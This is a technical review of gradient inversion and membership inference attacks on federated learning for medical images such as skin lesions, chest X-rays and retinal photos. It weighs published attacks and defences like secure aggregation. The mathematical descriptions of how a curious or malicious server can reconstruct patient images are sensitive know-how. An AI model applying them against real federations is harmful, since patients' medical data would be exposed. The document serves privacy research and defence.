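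The assumed share of melanomas, 5%, is realistic. *The Skin Classification Project*, a doctoral thesis (Haggenmüller, 2023), cites a German screening study in which doctors suspected melanoma in about 1.8% of participants and biopsies confirmed it in 0.1%, or roughly one in 18 of those suspected. A missed melanoma may grow thicker before anyone finds it, which lowers the patient's chance of survival. False alarms lead to avoidable biopsies, and the thesis estimates that screening in Germany causes about 170,000 of them a year.

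Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, because 15 lesions are so few among 10,000.

The loss may not show up in the AUROC, because the AUROC averages over every possible threshold and a clinic uses only one. For example, two models could both have an AUROC of 0.85. At a threshold that gives false alarms on 20% of harmless lesions, model A might catch 90% of melanomas and model B 87%. At a stricter threshold, with false alarms on only 5% of harmless lesions, model B might catch 37% of melanomas and model A 23%. Model B's advantage there is useless, because no clinic would choose a threshold that misses most melanomas, but it still counts towards the AUROC.

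On the external set, the federated model had a higher AUROC than the centralised model but missed about 27 melanomas, compared with nine. It also raised fewer false alarms, about 34 compared with 63. A lower threshold would have caught more of the melanomas, so the federated model was not necessarily worse, but a hospital that looked only at AUROC would not know that it needed to adjust the threshold.

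The review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* reports the AUROCs as accuracy, which makes the results look even better. It gives the federated model's accuracy on the external set as 91.26%, but the model classified about 82% of those lesions correctly.

Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* by choosing a threshold before the study, with a target sensitivity of 95%, and then checking whether the model reached that sensitivity. Trials of privacy defences could do the same, using one threshold rule for both the protected and the unprotected model.

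A three-point fall in sensitivity means about four more misses among the 142 melanomas in the external set, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial that tested the two models on separate groups of patients would need about 1,800 melanomas in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%, by the standard sample-size formula. Testing both models on the same lesions would require fewer melanomas, but probably still more than most skin-lesion test sets contain.

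## GradInvDiff: rebuilding images from ordinary training updates

Joint training helps a small hospital only if the hospitals keep sending updates to a server. The operator of an honest-but-curious server can copy and study each update without the hospitals noticing. Simple division doesn't work on the convolutional layers at the start of most image classifiers, so the operator has to search for the image.

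### Searching for an image that fits the gradient

The server's operator has the model weights sent to the hospital and the gradient the hospital returned. Gradient inversion starts with a guess, often an image of random noise. The operator computes the gradient the guess would produce, compares it with the hospital's gradient, and adjusts the guess's pixels to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the guess may look like the hospital's image.

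Hospitals usually train on batches, so the operator has to guess all *B* images in a batch together. If $g$ is the observed gradient, $f_w$ the model with weights $w$, and $y_i$ the label of image *i*, the attack looks for

$$\hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_B = \arg\min_{x_1,\dots,x_B} D\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_w L\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big),\; g\right)$$

which is the set of images whose average gradient comes closest to $g$. *D* is the measure of mismatch. In GradInvDiff, Wang and colleagues use the cosine distance:

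$$D(g', g) = 1 - \frac{\langle g', g\rangle}{\lVert g'\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The distance is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. If the observed gradient is (3, 4), a guess with gradient (4, 3) has a distance of 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A guess with gradient (6, 8) has a distance of 0, because the distance depends only on direction.

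The formula needs the labels, which the operator usually works out beforehand from the gradient of the last layer. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) recovered the labels of everyday photographs this way, with 100% accuracy in batches of 32 and 92% in batches of 128. In a skin-lesion model, the operator may therefore learn which diagnoses a batch contains before recovering any picture, though not which patients have them.

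Researchers disagree about why the search often fails. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) describes the problem as often under-determined, meaning that different images can fit the same gradient. If so, the update lacks some of the information, and the attacker has to get it from elsewhere. Fan and colleagues argue that the true image is very probably the only exact solution and that older attacks search badly. For example, a 10-layer network has 4.9 million weights, and a batch of 128 small images of handwritten digits has about 100,000 pixels, which gives 48 equations for every unknown pixel. They also found that an older attack stopped at a gradient mismatch of 0.15 to 0.2, while a visibly noisy copy of the true image had a mismatch of less than 0.1. The attack had therefore stopped before reaching the true image, rather than finding a second solution.

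With larger images, an attacker can have fewer equations than unknown pixel values. A batch of 64 colour images at 224 by 224 pixels contains 9.6 million values, about twice as many as the 10-layer network has weights, so the attacker also needs some outside knowledge of what images look like.

### From plain matching to learned priors

Ligeng Zhu and colleagues first demonstrated gradient inversion in 2019, on small networks, simple images and batches of at most eight. They adjusted the image and its label together and measured the gradient mismatch by Euclidean distance. In 2020, Geiping's team switched to cosine distance and added a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, since natural images are mostly smooth. *See through Gradients* (2021) extended the attack to batches of detailed photographs, but it relied on extra statistics from inside the network that hospitals don't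 have to share.

A smoothness penalty is a crude description of what a medical image looks like. A learned prior is a much better one. It is a generative model trained on similar images, which fills in what the gradient leaves open. In the simplest version, a generator *G* turns a short list of numbers *z* into a realistic image, and the attacker searches for the *z* that gives the best match,

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z} D\Big(\nabla_w L\big(f_w(G(z)), y\big),\; g\Big)$$

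so that every candidate already looks like a plausible image. The cost is that a plausible image can be wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior*, took the gradient from 30 photographs of one person and generated a single representative face. Software detected a face in all of the reconstructions, compared with 95% of the original photographs. But the reconstructed face had the right gender only 71% of the time, against 94% for the originals.

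Attacks that use learned priors also assume that the generator's training images resemble the target's, as *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. Fan and colleagues consider such images hard to collect in healthcare, where data is scarce. Dermoscopic images are easier to collect, because public archives hold many thousands of them.

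By November 2026, attacks were also targeting language models and exploiting leakage that builds up over several training rounds, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

### Steering a diffusion model with the gradient

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it in many small steps. At each step, it predicts a slightly cleaner version and then adds back a little random noise. Without guidance, a model trained on chest X-rays would produce a realistic X-ray of no particular person. An attacker can use a hospital's gradient to steer it towards a real patient's X-ray.

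In 2024, *Federated Learning Vulnerabilities* did this by pushing each step towards a better gradient match. Wang and colleagues, who presented GradInvDiff at the MICCAI medical imaging conference in 2025, object that this push has a constant strength and can drag the image away from anything realistic. Their attack takes the diffusion model's prediction at step *t*, $\mu_\theta$, and adjusts it to fit the gradient better, which gives $\mu_t^*$. It then blends the two:

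$$\mu = \gamma_t\,\mu_t^* + (1-\gamma_t)\,\mu_\theta$$

The weight $\gamma_t$ falls steadily from 1 at the noisy start to 0 at the end, so the gradient has the most influence while the outline forms, and the diffusion model then finishes the fine detail. The attack also restricts the random noise to the line between the two predictions, so the noise doesn't push the image in an unrelated direction.

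The diffusion models were trained on public images of the same type as the targets. Wang and colleagues told the conference's reviewers that they kept all the target images out of the training data. This rules out simple copying, but it suggests that the training and target images came from the same collections. If so, the models matched the targets better than they would match images from a hospital with different equipment and patients. Many patients in the public chest X-ray collection have more than one X-ray there, so excluding an image would not necessarily exclude the patient.

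### What the GradInvDiff results show

Wang and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and ResNet18, a newer one with 18 layers. The images were chest X-rays, slices of liver CT scans, and microscope pictures of blood cells. The X-rays measured 224 by 224 pixels and the others 64 by 64. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for each attack.

| Attack | Blood cells, LeNet | Blood cells, ResNet18 | Chest X-ray, LeNet | Chest X-ray, ResNet18 | Liver CT, LeNet | Liver CT, ResNet18 |
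|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's 2019 attack | 11.5 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 2020 version that infers labels first | 11.0 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 18.9 | 11.5 | 20.2 | 15.7 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| *Federated Learning Vulnerabilities* | 19.4 | 14.4 | 20.1 | 16.8 | 19.2 | 15.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20.7 | 17.8 | 21.3 | 16.4 | 23.6 | 20.7 |

GradInvDiff did best in five of the six columns. On blood cells, it beat the Geiping team's attack, which has no learned prior, by 1.8 dB with LeNet and 6.3 dB with ResNet18. The prior helped most where matching alone did badly, as one would expect if it was supplying detail that matching missed.

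The exception, chest X-rays with ResNet18, shows how hard it is to judge the detail a diffusion model fills in. GradInvDiff had slightly lower PSNR and SSIM there than the 2024 attack, but a much better score on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to compare how two images look (0.249 against 0.589, where lower is better). Wang and colleagues attribute this to a known trade-off between visual quality and pixel accuracy. But a diffusion model that added sharp, typical lung markings in slightly the wrong places would produce the same pattern of scores, and the resulting X-ray could look convincing while misrepresenting the patient's lungs.

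Their further tests on blood cells varied the conditions:

| Blood cells | LeNet (dB) | ResNet18 (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 20.7 | 17.8 |
| One image, noise added to the gradient | 19.6 | 16.9 |
| Batch of four | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Batch of eight | 16.7 | 12.9 |
| One image, without the blended prediction | 14.3 | 11.3 |
| One image, without the restricted noise | 16.5 | 12.6 |

The blending result is the best evidence that the gradient supplies information about the image. Without the blending, PSNR fell by about 6.5 dB on both networks, and on LeNet the attack did worse than the Geiping team's, which used no diffusion model. A stronger test would compare the reconstructions with images that the same diffusion model generates without any gradient, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. They describe the recovered details as diagnostically critical but report no test in which doctors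 read the images.

GradInvDiff's main limit is batch size. With ResNet18, the typical pixel error rose from 13% of the intensity range for one image to 23% for a batch of eight. For comparison, FLamby's skin-lesion benchmark uses batches of 64.

The added noise lowered the quality of the rebuilt images by only about one decibel, which Wang and colleagues present as evidence of robustness. One reviewer took the noise for differential privacy and was "highly doubtful if a meaningful guarantee was used". Wang and colleagues replied that they had added plain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, not used full differentially private training. The test therefore shows that a little noise is a weak defence, but it does not test differential privacy. The reviewer also pointed out that both networks are very small, and Wang and colleagues left larger networks and more realistic federated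 settings to a later paper.

### Attacks on skin-lesion images

Das and colleagues had earlier tested attacks on skin images with MedPFL, their 2023 framework. They shrank melanoma images from 300 by 300 pixels to 32 by 32, attacked 100 of them with each method, and counted a reconstruction as successful if its SSIM was at least 0.9.

| Attack | Network | Success | Average SSIM | Time per image |
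|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's 2019 attack | Small convolutional | 47% | 0.48 | 1 minute |
| A variant of it | Small convolutional | 49% | 0.50 | 51 seconds |
| Geiping and colleagues | ResNet18, untrained | 62% | 0.90 | 100 minutes |
| Geiping and colleagues | ResNet18, trained on everyday photographs | 82% | 0.93 | 81 minutes |

The two faster attacks mostly either succeeded or failed completely. In the second row, the average SSIM was 0.50, but the 49% that succeeded had an SSIM of at least 0.9, so the rest can have averaged no more than about 0.12. The average describes hardly any of the patients, because roughly half had an almost perfect copy of their image recovered and the others had nothing recognisable recovered.

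Some of the other results are harder to trust. The slower attack has a better SSIM than the faster one, but its mean squared error is about ten times as large, probably because the researchers calculated the errors on different scales. For COVID-19 X-rays, the lowest level of added noise apparently improved the reconstructions, raising SSIM from 0.55 to 0.98, so the two figures may not cover the same images. On the melanoma images, the same noise level reduced SSIM from 0.50 to 0.02. The study doesn't report how the noise affected diagnosis. At 32 by 32 pixels, a reconstruction can show a lesion's colour and rough outline, but the fine pigment patterns that dermatologists examine are mostly lost before the attack begins.

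FedLeak, an attack by Fan and colleagues, uses no learned prior. It matches only the largest entries of the gradient, which respond most to changes in the image, and takes smaller steps when it is about to overshoot. They tested it on dermoscopic images from HAM10000 at a more realistic size, 224 by 224 pixels, with a 10-layer network already trained on everyday photographs.

| Batch size | FedLeak (dB) | Better of two attacks with learned priors (dB) |
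|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.4 | 14.5 |
| 32 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| 64 | 22.2 | 11.5 |

FedLeak reconstructs batches of 64 images with a higher PSNR than GradInvDiff achieves on a single small blood-cell image with LeNet. The images and networks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it weakens the idea that an attacker needs a learned prior to handle normal batch sizes.

Skin images are probably easier to rebuild because they are simple. Fan and colleagues attribute their good results on dermoscopic images to the lack of the complex structures found in tissue slides, where the same attack reached 16.1 to 18.4 dB. The smoothness penalty also suits images that are mostly even-toned skin.

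But simple images also raise PSNR. If an image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.1, a flat rectangle in its average shade scores 20 dB. Fan and colleagues treat anything above 20 dB as a sign that an attacker can recover the content of nearly all images. That threshold may be too low for a pale, low-contrast mole.

The dermoscopic test also covered only the case where each hospital sends its gradient after a single training step. Fan and colleagues tested more steps only on tissue slides. With batches of 16, PSNR fell from 18.4 dB after one step to 14.3 after eight and 13.6 after twelve. After twelve steps, three volunteers judged that about 20% of the reconstructions clearly showed the same content as the originals. A hospital that contributes a few hundred images could therefore still expose some patients, although the rate might differ for skin images.

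Attacking one update for the full 10,000 repetitions took about 20 minutes on a single graphics card, so the computing time would not deter a server operator. But the attack requires access to each hospital's separate update. It became ineffective when Fan and colleagues gave it only the sum of updates from three participants.

### Attacks on other types of network

Networks that start with a fully connected layer remain much easier to attack, even with large batches. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recover one image exactly by dividing its gradients, subtract its contribution from the update, and repeat.

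If the two three-pixel images from the earlier example, (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), both activate the same neuron, their gradients are added together. The neuron's weight gradients are then (−0.17, −0.29, −0.23) and its bias gradient is −0.5, so dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives only a mixture of the images. If another neuron responds to the first image alone, the attacker can recover that image from it and compute the image's contribution to the shared neuron, which is (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Subtracting that leaves (−0.09, −0.01, −0.03) and −0.1, and dividing these gives the second image exactly.

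An honest-but-curious server using this method recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128. The method requires a gradient from a single training step. It does not work on LeNet or ResNet18, because both start with convolutional layers.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together, are a more practical concern because many hospitals may prefer to adapt a large pretrained model than to train their own. Low-rank adaptation, a common way to do this, trains only a small set of added weights. For a small vision transformer, it can cut the update from about 21 million numbers to 3.5 million or fewer, which should give an attacker less information. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) found that, with these smaller updates, different starting guesses led to different images, some with their patches in the wrong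 order.

To recover the missing patch layout, the researchers had the server choose a model with trainable position markers in every layer. These markers record where each patch belongs, and the attacker can recover the layout from their gradients. Combined with a learned prior, the markers raised PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9 dB for a single everyday photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, and from 11.7 to 19.5 dB for faces at 128 by 128 pixels. Without a learned prior, the markers made little difference. The researchers tested no medical images.

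Badiya and colleagues call this server honest-but-curious, because servers normally choose the model and the hospitals benefit from this model. The model's accuracy on everyday photographs was 97.8%, against 97.7% for the standard version. But a server that picks a design in order to extract images fits the usual description of a malicious server, even if it follows the protocol afterwards. A hospital could not detect this purpose from the model's accuracy, and would have to ask why the design includes the extra markers.

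The attack weakened with larger batches, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 largely prevented it. When each participant trained on 16 images over several steps before sending an update, the markers still helped, but PSNR reached only 13.1 to 13.6 dB.

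## A retest of image recovery under realistic training

GradInvDiff and FedLeak both rebuilt recognisable images from ordinary updates, but mostly under conditions that suited the attacker, such as an update from a single training step. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Hoseini and colleagues (2025, revised October 2026) tested whether gradient inversion still works on the networks and training methods that developers use in practice. They concluded that an honest-but-curious server poses no critical risk of image reconstruction when the model is modern and built for performance.

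Most of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish federated learning company that benefits if hospitals believe the method is safe. The team has published its attack code, so others can rerun the tests. The researchers worry that poorly assessed risks will end useful health projects, citing a Swedish pilot that stopped after a regulator raised the possibility of reconstruction.

### Normalisation layers and training mode

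Much of the disagreement between attack studies comes from normalisation layers, which rescale a network's features to keep training stable. In batch normalisation, the usual kind in convolutional networks, a feature with value $x$ becomes

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In training mode, the layer calculates the mean and variance from the current batch. In inference mode, which is meant for using a finished model, it applies fixed running averages collected during training.

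Many attack studies compute the hospital's gradient in inference mode, which uses fixed averages. This helps the attacker, who has the same averages and can repeat the hospital's calculation exactly. In training mode, each image's features depend on the other images in the batch, and the attacker knows neither the images nor their averages.

A hospital can give those averages away, however. Each training step moves the running mean slightly towards the batch's own mean, and with a common setting the rule is

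$$\bar\mu_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,\bar\mu + 0.1\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

Valadi and colleagues' strongest attack recovers the batch means from the running means that the hospital returns, then steers its guess towards an image that would produce them. If the server sends out a running mean of 0.50 and receives 0.53 back, the batch mean was (0.53 − 0.9 × 0.50)/0.1 = 0.80. After two training steps, the returned value is $0.81\,\bar\mu + 0.09\,\mu_1 + 0.10\,\mu_2$, and the server cannot work out the two batch means from that one number. If the hospital does not share its running means, the attack tries batches of public images and uses the means of those that best match the gradient.

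The position of the normalisation layer also affects image recovery. The standard ResNet18 normalises after each convolution, while a variant with the same depth, width and capacity normalises before it. Valadi and colleagues recovered recognisable images from the variant in training mode, but they could attack the standard network successfully only in inference mode.

### The feasibility probe

A failed attack may mean that the gradient doesn't lead to the image, or only that the attacker tuned the search badly. Valadi and colleagues use a probe to tell these apart. It requires the true image, so it is a diagnostic tool and not an attack. The probe follows a straight path from random noise $x_0$ to the true image $x^*$:

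$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^*$$

The researchers evaluate the attack's objective, which combines the gradient mismatch with penalties for implausible images, at 141 points along a path from $\alpha = -0.2$ to $\alpha = 1.2$. The true image is at $\alpha = 1$, and the objective should be lowest there if the attack is to succeed.

Many changes to a noisy picture, such as smoothing it, could lower the objective, so a falling objective doesn't by itself show that it points to the patient's image. At every fifth point, the researchers therefore compare the direction of the true image with ten random directions, each a smooth pattern of changes across the picture. For example, if a small step towards the true image lowers the objective by 0.010 and the same step in the random directions lowers it by at most 0.003, the objective points to the patient's image in particular. If the random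 steps lower it by 0.008 to 0.012, the objective offers no useful guidance. The team repeats the test from ten noise images and uses the same random directions for every network, so differences between networks don't come from which directions were drawn.

The probe follows only straight lines, whereas a real search can take a curved route. A network that resists the probe may also send a gradient that still determines the image, because a problem can have one solution but no slope that leads to it. A better search method might then recover the image where this objective fails.

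### Results for image classifiers

For the main comparison, Valadi and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, at 224 by 224 pixels. They made the attack easier by using one image per update, giving the attacker the correct label, and leaving out dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. From a sample of five photographs, they chose the one easiest to recover from a transformer called Swin-T, then tried 30 times to recover it from each network.

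| Network | Best SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Some recognisable structure and colour |
| SwinV2-T, its successor | 0.338 | Faint overall colour |
| ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network | 0.343 | Faint overall colour |
| MaxViT-T, part convolutional and part transformer | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |

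Swin-T was the only network from which a partly recognisable image could be recovered, and recovery failed when the batch grew from one image to two. SwinV2-T has a similar number of weights, but the attack failed on it even with one image. The researchers take this as a sign that changes made to improve performance also happen to reduce leakage. ViT-B/16 first merges each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which removes fine spatial detail from the gradient. Earlier researchers had successfully attacked a version of it, but with non-standard settings.

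The judgments of whether recovery succeeded depend heavily on visual inspection. ConvNeXt-T's SSIM was only 0.044 below Swin-T's, yet the researchers counted one as a failure and the other as a partial success. The SSIM was just 0.054 for the ResNet18 variant that leaked in training mode, although the researchers could recognise content in the recovered images. SSIM values from different images and networks are therefore not comparable here.

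The choice of photograph also limits the comparison, because the easiest of five photographs for Swin-T may not be the easiest for ViT-B/16. A server operator would see updates from thousands of images and be interested in the worst case. Das and colleagues' attacks on melanoma images mostly either succeeded or failed completely, so a test on a single image could easily miss the vulnerable ones.

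Image size made a large difference. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to recover, and one of 224 by 224 has 49 times as many. When Valadi and colleagues adapted the networks to the smaller size, Swin-T and SwinV2-T both leaked, but the other three still did not. The adaptation also mattered. ConvNeXt-T's first layer normally shrinks the input fourfold in each direction, which discards too much of a tiny image. Removing that step raised its accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the attack still failed. Studies that run a network designed for large images on tiny ones without adapting it may therefore overstate the danger. These results are a reason not to assume that Das and colleagues' success rates at 32 by 32 pixels apply to full-size dermoscopic images.

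### Object detectors and frozen layers

Valadi and colleagues also attacked object detectors, which draw boxes around things in a picture and resemble the models hospitals use to locate lesions or medical devices. All three detectors resisted the attack in training mode, even though the attacker knew the correct boxes, but one became vulnerable in inference mode. In an earlier version of the study, the attack worked on the YOLOv8-nano detector only after the team simplified its design, switched it to inference mode and used a single image. Attacking the unmodified detector produced a uniform grey picture, even in inference mode.

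Models are sometimes trained in inference mode in practice. Developers who adapt a pretrained model with small batches often freeze its batch normalisation layers, because averages over a few images are unstable. A frozen layer uses fixed averages, as it would in inference mode. Two of the detectors, RetinaNet and DETR, come with frozen layers, and the researchers had to replace RetinaNet's with trainable ones to test it in training mode. A hospital that fine-tunes a pretrained model may therefore be training in the more vulnerable mode for reasons unrelated to privacy.

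### Priors and medical images

The researchers tested only attacks without learned priors and assumed that the server would not alter the model. They acknowledge that the retest did not cover common medical-imaging set-ups. They argue that a prior can sharpen a picture whose structure is already in the gradient but cannot supply information that the gradient lacks. GradInvDiff only partly supports this, because its prior helped most where gradient matching alone did badly.

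Valadi and colleagues also object that some attacks use generators trained on the target's own dataset, data that a real server operator would not have. This criticism is fair for everyday photographs, which vary widely, but weaker for dermoscopic images, which all show a lesion surrounded by skin and are easy to download in bulk.

Three studies of medical images help to show how much this matters.

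Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, used chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. They all worked at NVIDIA, which develops the federated learning software they used. They simulated nine hospitals training a pretrained ResNet18 in training mode. Eight had between 8 and 512 images each and trained in batches of four or eight. The ninth had a single image, so each of its updates came from one training step on one patient.

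The attacker started from an average X-ray made from another public collection. To decide whether anything had leaked, the researchers measured whether the reconstruction was closer to the original than that starting image was:

$$\text{relative leakage} = \frac{\text{SSIM}(\text{original},\text{reconstruction}) - \text{SSIM}(\text{original},\text{start})}{\text{SSIM}(\text{original},\text{start})}$$

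The starting image had an SSIM of 0.37 with the ninth hospital's X-ray. A reconstruction at 0.30 would give −0.19, meaning the attack had produced a worse match than a generic X-ray. Comparing reconstructions with the starting image is more informative than using SSIM alone, because all chest X-rays look somewhat alike. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that reconstructions with an SSIM of about 0.5 could still be unrecognisable.

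Only the ninth hospital leaked its image. The reconstruction was close enough for software to pick out the original among the X-rays of all nine hospitals. In later rounds, the reconstructions for the other hospitals began to look like real X-rays, but none matched a patient in the training data. The attack also recovered the ninth hospital's image more clearly late in training. A network trained from scratch leaked less than one pretrained on everyday photographs, so testing an attack only on an untrained network could understate the risk to a hospital that starts from a pretrained model.

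The ninth hospital's result seems to conflict with Valadi and colleagues' failure to attack a standard ResNet18 in training mode. They argue that the NVIDIA attack relies mostly on the normalisation averages and the predictable structure of medical images, and would not work on everyday photographs. They mistakenly describe the NVIDIA images as MRI scans, but their point also applies to X-rays. This offers hospitals little reassurance, because their images are predictable. A server that receives both the gradient and the averages can use whichever reveals more, and when a batch contains one image, the averages describe one patient. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that the attack fails if the hospital doesn't send the averages, although each hospital then ends up with its own version of the model.

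Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, attacked a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Four hospitals with 79 patients between them took part in training. The recovered images showed the rough outline of the head but no identifiable anatomy, and had an SSIM of 0.16 and a PSNR of 11 dB.

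The researchers call their test an upper bound on the risk because they attacked one image slice at a time. However, they used Zhu's 2019 attack, which has no prior and was the weakest or nearly the weakest in every GradInvDiff comparison. They partly attribute the poor reconstructions to batches that mix several patients, but that cannot explain a failure with a single slice. The result is evidence that an old attack fails on this network, but it is weaker evidence that the network is safe.

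Raggio and colleagues also tried a different attack on the same model, membership inference, which worked very well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 at the four hospitals. In this attack, the server operator already has a patient's MRI and CT scans and wants to know whether a hospital trained on them. The operator computes the gradient those scans would produce and measures its similarity to each hospital's update. The other hospitals' scores provide a baseline for a patient who was not in the training data. If those scores average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a score of 0.05 for the target hospital is three standard deviations above average, which strongly suggests membership.

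Secure aggregation reduced the AUROC to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54, with no noticeable loss in the quality of the synthetic CT scans. The researchers describe these values as near random, but 0.23 is far from the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and an attacker who knew to reverse every guess would score 0.77. The hospital with the 0.23 result had only 15 patients, so the low value may be due to chance.

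The study on retinal images is the most concerning of the three. Nielsen, Wilms and Forkert (2025), in *A novel gradient inversion attack framework to investigate privacy vulnerabilities*, attacked models that estimate a person's age from a photograph of the retina. They used public data to translate the reconstructions into more realistic retinal images. Across three convolutional networks, including ResNet18, they could identify over 92% of the training participants from the reconstructed blood vessels alone. They still extracted substantial information after adding differential privacy.

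The 92% figure shows that the reconstructions preserved each person's vessel pattern, which is more informative than a high SSIM. An attacker would still need a named photograph of the same eye to identify the patient. Nielsen and colleagues used older networks than most of those in Valadi's main comparison and aided the attack with outside images. Both choices are plausible in medicine, where ResNet18 remains common and public retinal collections are large.

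### Which hospitals remain exposed

Patient images are most clearly at risk when a hospital sends an update computed from one image, or very few, in a single step. This could happen if the hospital joined a federation for a rare disease, or if the protocol collected a gradient after every batch instead of after a full pass through the data. A federation can avoid this by setting a minimum number of images and training steps per round.

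The risk is harder to judge for a small hospital that makes several steps per round. The smallest Vienna site in FLamby would make six steps on 351 dermoscopic images. In the NVIDIA study, hospitals with as few as eight images and two steps did not leak patient images. But that attack dates from 2022, and FedLeak later recovered some tissue images even after twelve steps. The risk is probably low for most patients at the Vienna site, but there is no good evidence that it is zero.

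Neither the retest nor the three medical studies covered dermoscopic images, so FedLeak's results on HAM10000 remain the most relevant evidence for them. Valadi and colleagues' failures with two everyday photographs on Swin-T do not overturn FedLeak's successes with 64 skin images on a convolutional network, because both the images and the networks differ. Until someone runs the probe on skin images, a hospital that trains an older convolutional network, freezes the normalisation layers or shrinks its images heavily should assume that a server could recover some of them from a single-step update.

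*Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data* (Wilson) shows that any honest-but-curious participant, not just the server, can launch reconstruction attacks on the others. Averaging over many hospitals makes this harder, but it gives no protection in a federation of two.

Other patient information may be exposed even when the images are safe. The review *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* recommends assessing image reconstruction separately from the inference of diagnoses, membership, demographic traits and biometric patterns. Valadi and colleagues limit their conclusion to images and call for research into weaker signals that updates may carry. For example, the same updates from Raggio's model that gave only a blurred head outline revealed almost perfectly who was in the training data.

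The protection that Valadi and colleagues found also depends on who chooses the network. In most federations, the server's operator picks the design that every hospital trains, and moving the normalisation layers in front of the convolutions was enough to make ResNet18 leak in training mode.

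## MedLeak: a server that alters the model

A hospital that doesn't trust the server's operator can hide its update, usually through secure aggregation, which lets the server add up the hospitals' updates without seeing any single one. This works against an honest-but-curious server, but a malicious server can get around it by altering the model it sends out. In *MedLeak*, presented at a conference on connected health in June 2025, Shi, Zhang and colleagues recovered hundreds of chest X-rays and brain scans from a simulated federation this way.

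### How masks hide an update

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 2 and 4. A real update contains millions of numbers, and the protocol handles each one the same way. Each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 99, called a mask. One hospital in the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. All sums wrap around at 100, so 149 becomes 49 and −32 becomes 68.

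If A and B share the mask 61, A and C share 83, and B and C share 27, the hospitals send these numbers:

| Hospital | Update with masks | Number the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 61 + 83 = 149 | 49 |
| B | 2 − 61 + 27 = −32 | 68 |
| C | 4 − 83 − 27 = −106 | 94 |

The server adds 49, 68 and 94 to get 211, which wraps around to 11, the true sum of 5, 2 and 4. Each mask cancels because one hospital added it and another subtracted it. The server learns nothing about hospital A's update from 49 alone. A's update is 5 and its masks add up to 44 after wrapping, but an update of 6 with masks adding up to 43 would also have given 49, and every mask total is equally likely.

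Real systems wrap around at a much larger number. For federated averaging, each hospital multiplies its weights by its number of images before masking them, and the server divides the sum by the total number of images. If hospital C disconnects after A and B have sent their numbers, the masks they share with C no longer cancel, so practical protocols let the remaining hospitals remove those masks.

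The protection also depends on the hospitals not helping the server's operator. If C tells the operator that its update was 4, the operator learns that A's and B's updates add up to 7. If B also reveals its update, the operator can work out A's exactly.

When only two hospitals train together, masks can't stop either from working out the other's update. If hospital A's update is 5 and hospital B's is 2, the server sends back the sum, 7, and A subtracts 5 to get B's update. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because both hospitals need the combined model to continue training. Hospital A can then run attacks such as GradInvDiff or FedLeak on B's update.

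### Encrypted aggregation and its cost

Homomorphic encryption is another way to add up hidden updates. The hospitals encrypt their updates in a form that allows arithmetic on the encrypted values, and the server adds them without decrypting anything:

$$\text{Enc}(5)\oplus\text{Enc}(2)\oplus\text{Enc}(4)=\text{Enc}(11)$$

The server sends back the encrypted 11, and the hospitals decrypt it. Unlike with masks, the server doesn't learn the sum. The weak point is the decryption key, because if all the hospitals share one key, a server operator who gets it from any of them can read every update.

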